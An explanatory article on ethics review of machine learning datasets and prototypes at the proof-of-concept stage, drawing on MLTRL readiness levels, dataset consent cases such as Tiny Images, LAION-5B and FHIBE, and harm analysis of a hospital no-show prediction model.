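# Ethics review of machine learning datasets and models at the proof-of-concept stage

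## What is a proof of concept, and why review its ethics then?

In machine learning, a proof of concept is a prototype that a team runs on real, representative data to find out whether a method could serve a practical use. It comes after the method has worked in the laboratory and before anyone builds software that people will use or be subject to. Some organisations hold an ethics review at this point, which is a structured examination of the dataset and model for wrongs and harms. The review ends in advice or a decision on whether development goes ahead.

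Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will miss their appointments. Its past appointment records are the dataset. A team uses them to train a model, a program whose behaviour comes from patterns in data instead of hand-written rules. This model takes a patient's details and estimates the probability of a missed visit. It becomes a prototype when it has enough code around it to run from end to end. A prototype can run on invented records. It becomes a proof of concept when the team runs it on real records of the kind it would process in use. Patients' care does not change until the pilot, a limited trial in which staff act on the model's output. The action they take with a patient because of that output, such as making a reminder call, is the intervention. The application is the finished software inside the hospital's booking system.

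*Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders*, a systematic review of AI for a treatment that uses implanted brain electrodes, distinguishes a proof of concept from a pilot. Its nine-level grading scheme puts a proof of concept on past clinical data at level 4 and a pilot deployment at level 7.

Ethics review overlaps with audit and impact assessment. An audit, often done by an outside party, checks a system against criteria fixed in advance, such as a law, a standard or the maker's own promises. An impact assessment forecasts how a proposed use would affect people. Ethics reviewers can borrow from both, but they ask whether the work should continue and on what terms. They can ask this before there is a finished system to audit or a settled use to assess. An ethics review also goes further than a screening form. For example, the University of Rochester Medical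 Center's *Digital Ethics Preliminary Screening Checklist* (2025) describes itself as an early-stage screen, not a full ethics review, and is meant to direct doubtful projects to a consultation service.

Reviewers look for direct and indirect discrimination, among other wrongs. Direct discrimination is treating somebody worse because of a protected characteristic, a trait such as sex or ethnicity on which the law forbids discrimination. Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule that is the same for everybody puts one group at a disadvantage without adequate justification, even if nobody intends it. If the hospital's team deletes the ethnicity column from its records, the model can still flag one ethnic group more than another, because postcodes may act as a proxy, a variable that carries much of the same information.

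### The readiness levels

NASA engineers grade a technology's maturity on a scale of technology readiness levels, from basic principles to proven flight. Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2022) adapted the scale to machine learning in *Technology readiness levels for machine learning systems*. They judged NASA's process overkill for most software and made a leaner version with ten levels, the Machine Learning Technology Readiness Levels (MLTRL). Each level ends in a review that a project must pass before moving to the next. The reviewers either "graduate" the technology or hand back a list of tasks.

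| Level | Work | Review |
|---|---|---|
| 0. First principles | Reading, mathematics and early ideas, often with no data yet | The head of the research group, alone |
| 1. Goal-oriented research | Small experiments on sample or synthetic data | Members of the research team |
| 2. Proof of principle | Tests in simulated settings | Research claims must hold up; the team chooses between a prototype and more research |
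| 3. System development | Sturdier, prototype-grade code | Colleagues from applied AI and engineering join |
| 4. Proof of concept | Demonstration on real data | Go on to application development, or not |
| 5. Capability | Handover from research to product | Hard to pass, because passing commits resources |
| 6. Application development | Product-grade code for particular uses | Product requirements, legal compliance, ethics again |
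| 7. Integration | Fitting the model into existing systems | Data pipelines, test suites, ethics again |
| 8. Mission-ready | Final form, under expected conditions | Panel represents all stakeholders; deploy or not |
| 9. Deployment | Monitoring and updating | Repeated at regular intervals |

These level numbers do not match the older scale. In its standard nine-level version, listed in full in *A Semiautomated Classification System for Producing Service Directories*, proof of concept is level 3 and laboratory validation of a component is level 4. The mismatch matters because some companies tie requirements to level numbers. On its *AI Governance* page, for example, the energy company Equinor tells its developers to meet minimum requirements defined for each readiness level. A firm that copied "ethics at Level 4" onto the standard scale would hold the review one level too late.

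### What happens at Level 4

A team can use sample, simulated or benchmark data up to Level 3, but Lavin and colleagues treat real-world, representative data as critical at Level 4. They do so even for teams with good methods for checking synthetic data, because the gap between tidy research data and noisy real data only shows up when the model runs on real records. In practice the team collects more data or brings in a new dataset from an outside partner. The team also reports figures closer to what a user would notice, such as the number of false positives among the top predictions, alongside precision (the share of flagged cases that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases that the model catches).

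For many organisations, the proof-of-concept stage is also the first time that product managers and others outside the research group see the project, and they can catch problems the researchers miss. In a NASA project that trained a model to spot meteors in night-sky video, a Level 4 panel of machine learning researchers, engineers, domain scientists and product managers helped to find and fix an imbalance in the data. The team thought it would probably have missed the imbalance by itself. That account comes from the framework's own developers, though, and the flaw was technical, so it is only indirect evidence that mixed panels notice ethical problems.

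Lavin and colleagues write that ethics processes differ between organisations "but all should engage in ethics conversations at this stage". These conversations should cover how the team collected the data, what harm the model might do, and whether its effects might be discriminatory. The key decision is then whether to proceed to application development. Teams often pause a project that has passed, either to wait for a better time to commit resources or to move the technology into another project. Those are business reasons, and the description of Level 4 includes no rule for how an ethical finding should affect the decision.

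The Level 4 review itself is on firmer ground with security and privacy. Lavin and colleagues want the team to write these down as requirements and to attach a number to each one:

risk = p(failure) × value

Here p(failure) is the probability that the component fails, and value is a whole number from 1 to 10 for how much the component matters. This is useful for ranking weak spots. It is less useful for assessing discrimination, because disadvantaging one group counts as a failure only if the requirements include fairness.

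*Technology readiness levels for machine learning systems* names ethics again in the reviews at Levels 6 and 7. The Level 6 review includes an ethics "revisit" because the project is by then closer to real use, and legal compliance is mandatory. At Level 7 the panel should also emphasise ethics, because the team now has many test suites in place and would do this work less well if it waited until just before release. Every gated review, at every level, uses the organisation's ethics checklist because the people attending keep changing. A component that goes back to an earlier level, which Lavin and colleagues call a switchback, has to pass the reviews again on its way up. They compare the framework to "a pilot's checklist, not autopilot" and caution that it does not solve the problem of biased data.

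### The TRL Card

Each project has a TRL Card, a short report that the team extends at each level. The card lists the project's owners, reviewers, current level, and versions of the code, models and data. It also records knowledge that otherwise tends to stay with the developers, such as modelling assumptions and known biases in a dataset. Ethics considerations must appear on the card at all levels, usually with a link to an extended ethics checklist, a separate document with the full list of questions.

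A preprint of the paper by Lavin and colleagues (2021) includes a sample Level 4 card for "Neuropathology Copilot", a model that sorts scanned slides of brain tissue for an expert to check for cancer. The card gives an accuracy above 0.97 on the five main types of brain cancer, requires a human expert to stay involved, and states that nobody has validated the model for other diseases. The ethics entry is much thinner and covers only privacy. It records that the datasets are anonymised and that the pipeline runs without metadata, and it refers to the company's ethics checklist. It doesn't mention discriminatory effects, and if the metadata included patients' age, sex or ethnicity, running without it would also have stopped the team from comparing error rates between groups. The card is a shortened illustration, so it would be unfair to draw strong conclusions from it.

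In their published article, Lavin and colleagues promised to release templates and examples, including the checklist. They did so in a public code repository, MLTRL's *Machine Learning Technology Readiness Levels*, which has a blank card, two completed examples and the checklist. The ethics council of a 200-person machine learning startup drafted MLTRL's *Ethics checklist*, and it is not a general standard. It has separate questions for before development, after development and the organisation as a whole.

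In the framework's own example cards, a project got through Level 4, the proof-of-concept stage, with its ethics check unfinished. The project is a general-purpose optimisation algorithm. Its owner marked the ethics check "WIP" (work in progress), although the same card already includes the debrief that a team writes after graduating from the level. On the Level 8 card, for a later use of the algorithm in steering solar panels, the answer is "Yes". An optimiser for solar panels raises few questions about people, so perhaps nobody thought the check was urgent. The Level 4 card also lists only standard benchmark tests as data and leaves noisy data for later stages, which seems to conflict with the rule about real data.

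### From "ideally" to "all should"

The position on ethics became firmer between drafts, at least in part. In a short paper, *Technology Readiness Levels for AI & ML*, Lavin and Renard (2020) wrote that "ideally" an organisation has an ethics review process, and that Level 4 would be the appropriate place for it. In the first preprint of the longer paper, posted in January 2021, Lavin and colleagues replaced "ideally" with "all should engage". They kept that sentence almost word for word in the version that *Nature Communications* accepted in September 2022. The January preprint included the ethics revisit at Level 6 but no ethics review at Level 7, which they added in a revision.

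Lavin and Renard's ideal was a review process. The later text applies to everyone but calls for a conversation rather than a review process, and a team could hold that conversation in half an hour without taking minutes. The binding parts are the entry on the card and the checklist at each gate, and each organisation writes its own checklist.

### Is this the right moment?

Lavin and Renard chose Level 4 for the review because by then the team knows the AI's capabilities and datasets. De Jong (2025) explains in *Ethics Readiness of Technology* that the underlying problem goes back to a dilemma Collingridge described in 1980. People can still change a technology early on, when they do not know what it will do, but by the time they know, it is established in society and hard to change. Ethical assessment done too early is guesswork, and some philosophers complain that it treats hypothetical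 scenarios as actual problems.

De Jong matches the questions to the stage. Reviewers can ask about an idea's purpose and whose values it serves, then about design choices, applications and likely effects on users once there is a working prototype. In the hospital example, reviewers can only guess how many patients the model would wrongly flag until they have a prototype and can count them. De Jong's scale uses the standard numbering, and at levels 1 to 3, where a proof of concept falls, she recommends the broad questions and thinks forecasts of consequences are too speculative. But a machine learning prototype with measured errors on real records gives reviewers much more evidence than she assumes for those levels.

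The other reason to review at Level 4 is that changes cost less then, because programmers still expect to rewrite or scrap the code and the main commitment of resources comes at Level 5. This is earlier than common practice. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (2026) cites an OECD review which found that trust and quality marks for AI focused heavily on the late stages of development, when biased data may be too expensive to correct. But Level 4 is not early in the life of an idea, since a team with a running prototype has had a solid concept for some time. According to *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit* (2026), significant change becomes costly or unlikely once a design concept solidifies, because of organisational momentum and technical commitments.

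Ethics review at this stage works least well for data, because by Level 4 the team has already gathered real records, often a lot of them. If the people in those records never agreed to this use, a review can stop further use but cannot undo the collection. Academic conferences have the same problem, since data collection and experiments may be complete by the time reviewers see a full paper. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) proposes that authors first submit their plans for an early ethics review. The equivalent for a prototype would be a review before the team scales up its data, at Level 3 or sooner.

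The eventual use is also still unclear at Level 4, where teams explore several candidate applications. The hospital could use its model to decide whom to telephone or whose slot to double-book. A patient flagged wrongly would get an unnecessary phone call in the first case and might spend an hour in a crowded waiting room in the second. Reviewers who see only the prototype cannot tell how the hospital will use the model, which is presumably one reason the ethics review is revisited at Level 6.

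Several researchers would start ethics review with the idea. In *AI Mismatches*, Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025) analysed 774 AI cases and derived seven matrices for spotting risky concepts before development, chiefly by comparing the performance a model can realistically reach with the performance the task needs. They argue that gaps between the two are particularly difficult to address once development is underway. In *Making the Right Thing*, Jung, Saxena and colleagues (2025) add that some ethical issues are inherent in how a team formulates its problem, so later changes cannot fix them. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) urges teams to document decisions at this stage because those decisions affect the ethics of every later stage.

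Jung and colleagues also tried the idea out. They had professional AI developers compare many concepts side by side, weighing ethical risk together with technical, financial and user-acceptance risk. The participants were receptive and identified low-risk, high-benefit concepts. Because the study was a design probe, meant to provoke reactions rather than measure outcomes, it is weak evidence that choosing earlier prevents harm. The participants seldom brainstormed new products themselves, which left open who in a company does, and an idea-stage review is hard to hold if nobody can say where the ideas are chosen.

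The framework addresses this by putting ethics on the card from the start and using the checklist at every gate. That is reasonable for a project that begins at Level 0, although the only reviewer there is the head of the research group, and nobody from the product side is likely to take part before Level 4. But Lavin and colleagues observe that most machine learning projects start later, for instance at Level 4, often with existing methods or a model pretrained by another organisation. The approach suits these projects poorly because they have no earlier cards. Their proof-of-concept review is their first ethics record, so it must also cover the questions about purpose that belonged to the idea stage.

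## Was the data collected ethically?

Reviewers can find out how a prototype's data was collected and decide whether the team may keep using what it has already collected or obtained. Often nobody on the team knows how the data was collected, particularly when it came from the web or an outside partner, so someone has to write to the people who assembled it.

### Origin, consent and purpose

Reviewers start with provenance, which covers where each record came from and what people did to it afterwards. Suppose the hospital's appointment records come from three clinics, and one of them deletes the records of patients who move away. A list of the three clinics would not show that those records are missing. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) takes up the argument that documentation should cover both the data's sources and later changes, including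 filtering, removing duplicates and adding synthetic data.

Reviewers next check what the people in the records agreed to, and it helps to see the exact wording. Patients who gave a clinic their phone number so it could reach them have not agreed to a model that predicts how reliable they are. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) compares its own dataset with 27 others that contain images of people, and finds only four that mentioned consent. The makers of one of the four, Dollar Street, explained how they had obtained consent but had not given AI development as a purpose.

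Reusing data can be a problem even if the original collection was sound. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), a survey of dataset practice, gives the example of diabetes data on Pima people, which machine learning researchers have used thousands of times as a toy exercise. The checklist in the UK Statistics Authority's *Ethical considerations in the use of Machine Learning for research and statistics* (2021) covers whether others might reuse a project's data outside its original context, to the disadvantage of individuals or groups. Reviewers can also ask whether the prototype itself reuses data in this way, separately from any duties under data protection law. People in the data may well want to know that it is being reused. In *Contributing to Accessibility Datasets* (2023), researchers asked blind people about sharing photos from a study they had taken part in. All of them expected the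 researchers to do something about the risks, and six wanted someone to screen the photos for personal information.

A Creative Commons licence lets other people reuse a photograph without infringing copyright, but it does not mean the person in the picture consented. Prabhu and Birhane, in *Large image datasets* (2020), call confusing the licence with consent "the Creative Commons fallacy". Licence terms are also hard to enforce. According to *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020), 69% of the images in the face dataset MegaFace had licences that prohibited commercial use, but companies still obtained the dataset. Legal risk can begin early, since merely downloading some datasets can create liability, according to *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025).

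### Why public or anonymised data can still wrong people

When asked about consent, teams often point out that the data is public or anonymised. Such data may also fall outside a research ethics committee's remit, so the proof-of-concept review may be the only ethics review it gets.

People who are filmed or photographed in public have not necessarily agreed to be in a dataset. Computer vision researchers call such images "in the wild", and *Origins and Endpoints* (Harvey, 2021) traces them to sources including university campuses, CCTV feeds and social media. DukeMTMC, for example, contains video from eight cameras on the Duke University campus in 2014. Its creators filmed people without their consent and distributed the footage openly to researchers in the United States, Europe and China.

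Removing names gives limited protection. ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million web images, includes photographs of people taken without their consent on beaches and elsewhere. Prabhu and Birhane ran such photographs through a reverse image search engine and easily identified some of the people, mostly women, including teachers and medical professionals. They withheld further details to avoid drawing attention to the victims, so their paper does not show how often the method succeeds. Blurring faces does not fully solve the problem either. Xiang and colleagues point out that tattoos and birthmarks can still identify someone.

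People can be wronged even if nobody traces a record back to them. A hospital could train a model on anonymous patient histories from one neighbourhood and then use it to double-book the people who live there now. Thorough anonymisation also makes it impossible for patients to withdraw their data, because nobody can tell which records are theirs.

### Gaps and labels

Reviewers also need to know who is missing from the data. The hospital's records leave out people who never managed to book an appointment, so reviewers cannot tell from the prototype how the model would perform on them. In Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of news photographs released in 2007 to test face recognition, 77.5% of subjects are male, 83.5% are White, and fewer than 2% are aged 20 or under.

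The question also covers how the people who labelled the data were treated. Prabhu and Birhane note that image labelling relies on crowdwork platforms and often exploits underpaid workers. Annotators may also need protection when the material is disturbing. For *HarmPot* (2024), a dataset of harmful social media posts, the researchers capped each annotator at 200 texts a week, arranged counselling and held a compulsory weekly meeting where annotators could talk about what they had read. They avoided crowdsourcing so they could keep these protections in place.

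A label can also measure something other than what its name suggests. The hospital's "missed appointment" label may include patients whose letter went to an old address, so the model may partly predict the hospital's mistakes. Labels in image datasets are often guesses. For Labeled Faces in the Wild, crowd workers judged people's race and gender from their photos. Some labels describe things that no photograph can show, such as "bad person" and "orphan", which Prabhu and Birhane found in an image dataset from the Chinese company Tencent. ImageNet's curators concluded that only 158 of its 2,832 categories for people should remain.

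Finally, reviewers check whether people can withdraw their data. To allow this, the team needs a contact point, a way to find one person's records, and a rule for what to do with any model it has already trained on them.

### Datasheets for datasets

Most of these questions appear in a standard form. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, proposed that every dataset should come with a document like the datasheet that accompanies an electronic component. Their questions fall into seven groups: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. The wording discourages yes-or-no answers. They filled in a datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild as an example, and these are some of their answers in shortened form:

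| Group | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | For what purpose? | To study whether two photographs taken in uncontrolled conditions show the same person |
| Composition | What does it contain? | 13,233 face images with names |
| Collection | Was there an ethics review? | Unknown |
| Collection | Did the people consent? | No; they had appeared in the news, so the images were already public |
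| Labelling | Where did the names come from? | News captions |
| Uses | Could anything about the data cause harm in future uses? | Minimal risk, because the data was already public |

A reviewer should challenge the last answer, because publication in a newspaper does not justify every later use. The dataset is intended for face recognition, and four commercial systems have since advertised their performance on it.

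The "Unknown" also shows that a datasheet filled in late can have gaps. Gebru and colleagues want dataset creators to read the questions before collecting data, but they had to reconstruct this example from published sources. A team that first opens the form at the proof-of-concept stage will probably have similar gaps.

Gebru and colleagues tested the questions with product teams at two large technology companies. The teams tended to avoid a separate section on legal and ethical considerations in an early version, so the researchers spread those questions through the other sections. This seems a useful lesson for anyone who designs a review form. They also caution that a datasheet does not verify anything, and scoring the answers does not verify them either. *AI Data Development* (2025), a scorecard built partly on datasheets, gives a dataset one point for a clearly stated purpose, none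 for a vague one and minus one for none stated. Labeled Faces in the Wild would earn the point, although its creators did not ask anyone in it for consent.

### Tiny Images

Researchers at MIT and New York University introduced 80 Million Tiny Images in 2006. They took more than 50,000 nouns from WordNet, a database of English words, and used software to collect images for each noun from search engines. WordNet contains slurs, so the dataset did too. According to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*, nearly 2,000 images were labeled with the N-word, and other labels included "rape suspect". About 23% of the 79 million images showed people, none of whom had consented.

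The creators withdrew the dataset at the end of June 2020, days after Prabhu and Birhane published their audit. By then other papers had cited it more than 1,700 times. The creators apologised and asked researchers to delete their copies. They said they did not try to clean the dataset because it had too many images, and the images, at 32 by 32 pixels, were too small for people to recognise easily (quoted in *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research*, 2020).

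That is a fair reason for not checking the images by eye, but anyone could have searched the list of labels for slurs in an afternoon. Apparently nobody published a critique of the dataset for 14 years. Reviewers who cannot inspect every record can still read the list of categories.

### LAION-5B

LAION-5B was a much larger collection of more than 5.8 billion links to web images, with their captions. The non-profit LAION built it from a public web crawl, and developers used it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. *Multimodal datasets* (2021), an audit of LAION-5B's smaller predecessor, had already found serious problems with how LAION released its data.

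In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the index included links to child sexual abuse material. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023) describes how they compared images with the hashes (digital fingerprints) of known abuse images, and used classifiers and similarity searches to find new candidates. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’* gives a figure of more than 3,000 suspected instances, and the Stanford team put the number of live links to confirmed or likely material at 1,008. LAION took the dataset down on 19 December.

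LAION (2024) reports that it removed 2,236 links from its dataset without opening any of them. To do this, it used about 16 million hashes from child protection organisations in Britain and Canada, and further hashes from Stanford. It released the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024 with about 5.5 billion pairs of links and captions. LAION presents 2,236 as an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead, but this bound applies only to material that the organisations already knew about. The hashes that LAION used match exact copies, so they would miss new or altered images.

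LAION filtered its dataset for illegal content before the first release but concluded that filters alone are not reliable enough. If a team has scraped images from the web, the reviewer should therefore ask whether anyone has compared them with hash lists of known illegal images. Nobody should open suspected images to check.

The cleaning did not address consent, and it changed nothing for nearly all the people in the 5.5 billion images. Human Rights Watch reported 399 links that might expose private information about children, and LAION confirmed some of these and removed all that matched. The Decoder noted that critics had also objected to patient images in the original dataset.

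### FHIBE

Xiang and colleagues at Sony AI wanted to find out what it would take to collect images of people with proper consent. They published the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) in *Nature* in November 2025. It has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, and is meant to test models for bias.

An institutional review board approved the project before collection began. Companies that recruit crowdworkers then gathered the images, and everybody in a picture had to sign a consent form that explained how others would use the data, including biometric data. Participants had to be adults and, because the forms were in English, pass a short English test. Sony AI also barred the companies from paying people to recruit their friends, in case anyone felt pressured. Participants labelled most of their own personal traits, such as ancestry and pronouns.

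The companies had to pay at least the local minimum wage for the estimated time, and the median payment to the people pictured was 12 times that minimum. Participants can withdraw at any time and keep the money. The researchers promise to replace withdrawn images where they can, to preserve the dataset's size and diversity. But withdrawing does not by itself erase copies that others have already downloaded.

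This was expensive for a small dataset. The team paid nearly $308,500 for 28,703 images and had to discard most of them, including 5,855 because of problems with consent or copyright forms. Quality checks, legal services and a data platform added about $450,000. The total was about $74 per published image, excluding the salaries of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project at some point over two to three years. At the average purchase price of $10.75 per image, a dataset the size of Re-LAION-5B would cost roughly $59 billion.

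Good pay may also have attracted fraud. The team removed 3,848 images because they might not have shown the person who submitted them. They then checked a random sample of 400 of the remaining subjects by hand and found photographs of 14 online, so they estimate that about 3.5% of the remaining subjects were still suspicious. FHIBE's images are also less varied than web-scraped ones, and models did better on it than on web-scraped test sets for many tasks. A team that switches to consented test data may therefore see its error rates fall even if its model hasn't improved.

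### Why withdrawal after release works poorly

In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) studied what happened after the campus video dataset DukeMTMC and Microsoft's face dataset MS-Celeb-1M disappeared from their official websites in the first half of 2019. They sampled about a fifth of the papers that cited each dataset or its derivatives. In that sample alone, papers published in 2020 used DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times and MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times.

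Copies explain much of this. MS-Celeb-1M was still available on file-sharing sites, five derived datasets contained its images, and 20 public code repositories offered models trained on it. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, had earlier counted 135 papers that used DukeMTMC in some form, at least 116 of them through derived datasets. Microsoft's licence for MS-Celeb-1M allowed only non-commercial research, but Peng and colleagues found that just 3 of 21 repositories with models trained on the dataset had kept that restriction.

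The creators had also given little reason to stop using the datasets. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed its dataset "because the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised for breaking the university's research ethics rules, but not through any official channel for the dataset. As Ananny, Corry and colleagues point out in *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets*, there was no standard procedure for retiring a dataset.

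Use of MS-Celeb-1M may have declined since. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) reports only four projects still using it in December 2022, compared with 21 in the earlier study. The two studies used different searches, which could explain part of the drop.

A review that could block publication worked better. In 2020 the machine learning conference NeurIPS received a paper with results on DukeMTMC. The official in charge accepted it on condition that the researchers remove those results, state that nobody should use the dataset any more, and repeat the work on other data. The researchers agreed because they wanted to publish. Reviewers at the proof-of-concept stage have similar leverage over a team that wants to go on to development. If the data has not yet left the organisation, they may also have far fewer copies to find.

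### What a reviewer can do about a flaw

The mildest remedy is to drop the affected records, if the team can identify them. The team then has to retrain the model, because the current one has already learned from those records. It should also check which groups the removed records came from, since removing data over consent can leave some groups underrepresented. When Xiang and colleagues removed suspicious images, a disproportionate number showed older people and people with lighter skin.

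If people did not agree to this use, the team can ask them now. The hospital could do this because it has its patients' addresses. It would have to treat silence as refusal, and then test the model again because the patients who reply may differ from those who don't. A team that scraped its images from the web usually has no one to contact, as Gebru and colleagues acknowledge.

When neither is possible, the reviewers can require a different dataset, as NeurIPS did. This takes longer and costs more, and FHIBE suggests how much it can cost when the data is about people. *Multimodal datasets* also objects that closing a dataset often does little about the underlying problems. Peng and colleagues mention that researchers need access to old datasets to study the systems trained on them. The team can partly meet this need by keeping a full description of the data and the reason for dropping it.

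When a team replaces its data, reviewers should ask it to delete both the old data and the model trained on it, including any copies on laptops and test servers. Otherwise, people can still benefit from the old data through the model. The repositories that Peng and colleagues found let anyone benefit from MS-Celeb-1M without downloading its images. Deleting a model is easier with a prototype than with a finished product, although a team that started from a pretrained model may not know what data went into it.

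Some projects have no acceptable source of data. If a prototype needs people's faces or medical histories, and those people would refuse if asked, a better dataset will not help, and the reviewers should advise the team to stop.

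## What harms can be foreseen from a prototype?

A prototype can harm people even if everyone whose data it uses consented. At the proof-of-concept stage nobody has acted on the model's output yet, so reviewers have to work out what would happen if somebody did. They can measure how often the model errs on past records, but much of the harm depends on how staff would behave when using it and how patients would respond, which reviewers can't measure yet.

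### Six steps

No standard prescribes one method for this. The steps below combine parts of several published methods.

1. State the intended use and the intervention. "Predict missed appointments" is too vague. "Telephone high-risk patients two days before their visit" is specific enough to assess.
2. List everyone affected, including people who never touch the software. For the hospital this means flagged patients, the patients booked around them, receptionists, doctors, and relatives who might answer the phone.
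3. Go through a list of harm types for each of these people.
4. Write short scenarios in which staff use the model as planned, in which the model is wrong, and in which somebody misuses it.
5. Rate each harm for severity, likelihood and reversibility. The hospital can rebook a patient who left without seeing a doctor, but it cannot undo a late diagnosis.
6. Name a safeguard for each serious harm, and a person who is responsible for it.

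The list in step 3 is usually a harm taxonomy, which sorts harms into types. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, built one from 172 articles and frameworks. It has five main types:

| Type | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | A system stereotypes, demeans or erases a social group | An image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" returned a disproportionate number of pictures of Black women |
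| Allocative | People lose opportunities, resources or money | Advertisers used race to choose who would see housing adverts |
| Quality-of-service | A system works worse for some groups | Speech recognition had a word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers |
| Interpersonal | A system damages people's relationships, privacy, health or control over their lives | A woman whose car was malfunctioning learned that a second person was using its app |
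| Societal | A system damages institutions, culture, the economy or the environment | Automated financial systems fail at scale and set off a "flash crash" |

A list like this is useful because teams tend to think of the harms they already know. The hospital's engineers would probably think of wrong predictions, but they might miss representational harms, such as a "likely no-show" label changing how a doctor speaks to a patient.

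Shelby and colleagues acknowledge that their taxonomy can also narrow people's imagination. It draws mostly on English-language academic work with a Western outlook, and they warn against treating the list as final or using it alone to calculate how harmful a system is. As a simple precaution, reviewers can write down the harms they foresee before they see the list.

### The missed-appointment model

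The hospital could telephone the patients whom the model flags or double-book their slots, which means giving a second patient the same appointment time. The table applies the six steps to both interventions. The ratings are illustrative, and a real hospital would need to set its own.

| Scenario | Who is harmed, and how | Type | Severity | Likelihood | Reversible? | Safeguard and owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
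| Double-booking: a flagged patient comes after all | The patient waits longer, or leaves without seeing a doctor | Allocative | Medium | High | Partly | Do not double-book on individual risk; clinic manager |
| Double-booking: the model flags one ethnic group more often | That group waits longer than others | Allocative | High | High | Partly | Simulate waiting times by group before any pilot; data science lead |
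| Double-booking for several years | Patients tired of waiting stop seeking care | Societal | High | Unknown | Hardly | Track who stops coming; medical director |
| Reminder call: the patient was coming anyway | The patient gets a needless call | Interpersonal | Low | High | Yes | One call per visit, with an opt-out; booking supervisor |
| Reminder call: somebody else answers | A relative learns about the appointment | Interpersonal | High | Low | No | Give no details until the caller knows who is speaking; booking supervisor |
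| Reminder call: the model overlooks a patient who forgets | The patient gets no call and misses the visit | Quality-of-service, if this happens more in one group | Medium | Medium | Usually | Keep the standard text reminder for everybody; booking supervisor |
| Doctors see the risk score | They treat the patient as unreliable | Representational | Medium | Medium | Hardly | Show scores only to booking staff; software lead |
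| Misuse: a manager turns high-risk patients away | The patients lose access to care | Allocative | High | Unknown | Partly | Forbid it in writing and log who looks up scores; medical director |

Some evidence supports the double-booking rows. *Overbooked and Overlooked* (Samorani, Harris and colleagues, 2019) studied a large specialty clinic where Black patients were more likely than others to miss appointments. It showed that state-of-the-art scheduling systems would make the Black patients in its data wait about 30% longer.

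Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues (2022), in *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI*, explain that such a system has two parts. A model predicts each patient's probability of attending, and an optimiser then looks for the schedule with the lowest cost:

schedule cost = weighted sum of patients' waiting time, the doctor's idle time and the doctor's overtime

This penalises high-risk patients. If two patients each have a 90% chance of attending and their decisions are independent, both will turn up 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). If each has a 50% chance, both will turn up only 25% of the time. The optimiser therefore saves money by double-booking the people least likely to come, and those who do come have to wait.

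This harm would occur even if the predictions were perfectly accurate, because it comes from the intervention as much as from the prediction. Shanklin and colleagues attribute the difference in attendance largely to low income, which makes people more likely to arrive late or miss visits and is more common among Black Americans.

A clinic can use the same predictions to make reminder calls, without making anybody wait. Medical Xpress (2023) reports that an internal medicine clinic at MetroHealth, an American health system, did this, and that the researchers credited the calls with helping to close gaps in attendance between groups. The study was a randomised trial, although this account of it is the researchers' own.

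Some patients will miss their visits even after a call, and double-booking lets another patient use the time. A clinic that wants to keep double-booking can change the optimiser. Samorani and colleagues set theirs to minimise the waiting time of whichever racial group would wait longest, instead of everyone's total waiting time. This removed the racial gap and left the schedule about as efficient. None of the methods that ignored race was both fair and efficient. Removing variables that correlate with race, such as postcode and income, typically makes the predictions worse.

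The race-aware schedule closes the gap between groups, but individual patients still wait in double-booked slots. It also requires the clinic to use data on race, and laws on this vary by place. I would start with the calls, since a mistake there does the patient little harm.

Double-booking remains a common plan for handling predicted no-shows. *Bringing Precision to Pediatric Care* describes a no-show model for children's appointments that uses patients' demographic history, and proposes "strategic double booking" as the intervention. *Predicting pediatric diagnostic imaging patient no-show and extended wait-times*, from a children's hospital in Toronto, does warn that methods for reducing missed visits may have unequal socioeconomic effects.

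### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers use a more formal method, called failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), for aircraft and medical devices. A team lists the ways each part of a design could fail, works out what each failure would do, and decides which ones to deal with first. In the hospital's system, for example, a patient's contact record can contain an old phone number, in which case the reminder call reaches a stranger. The remedy is to confirm the number at each visit.

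In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues built FMEA into a framework for internal audits, which a company's own employees carry out before a product launches. The researchers knew of no earlier use of the method on ethical risks in production-scale AI. The framework has five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection (gathering the documents), testing and reflection. Auditors begin the FMEA during mapping, drawing on known problems with similar systems and interviews with the developers, and use it to decide what to test. During testing, they try inputs designed to make the system fail and update the analysis with the results. During reflection, they finish the risk analysis and write a plan with the engineers for reducing the risks.

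Raji and colleagues analyze two invented projects. The first is a seemingly harmless photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. Their analysis shows that it could exclude autistic people and people from cultures with different norms about smiling. The remedies include more varied training data and leaving the automatic trigger off unless the customer turns it on. The second project screens families for child abuse. A false alarm may separate a family that could have recovered, and a missed case may leave a child injured or dead. The company might stall or cancel this project. Because both projects are hypothetical, they show how the method works but are not evidence that it prevents harm.

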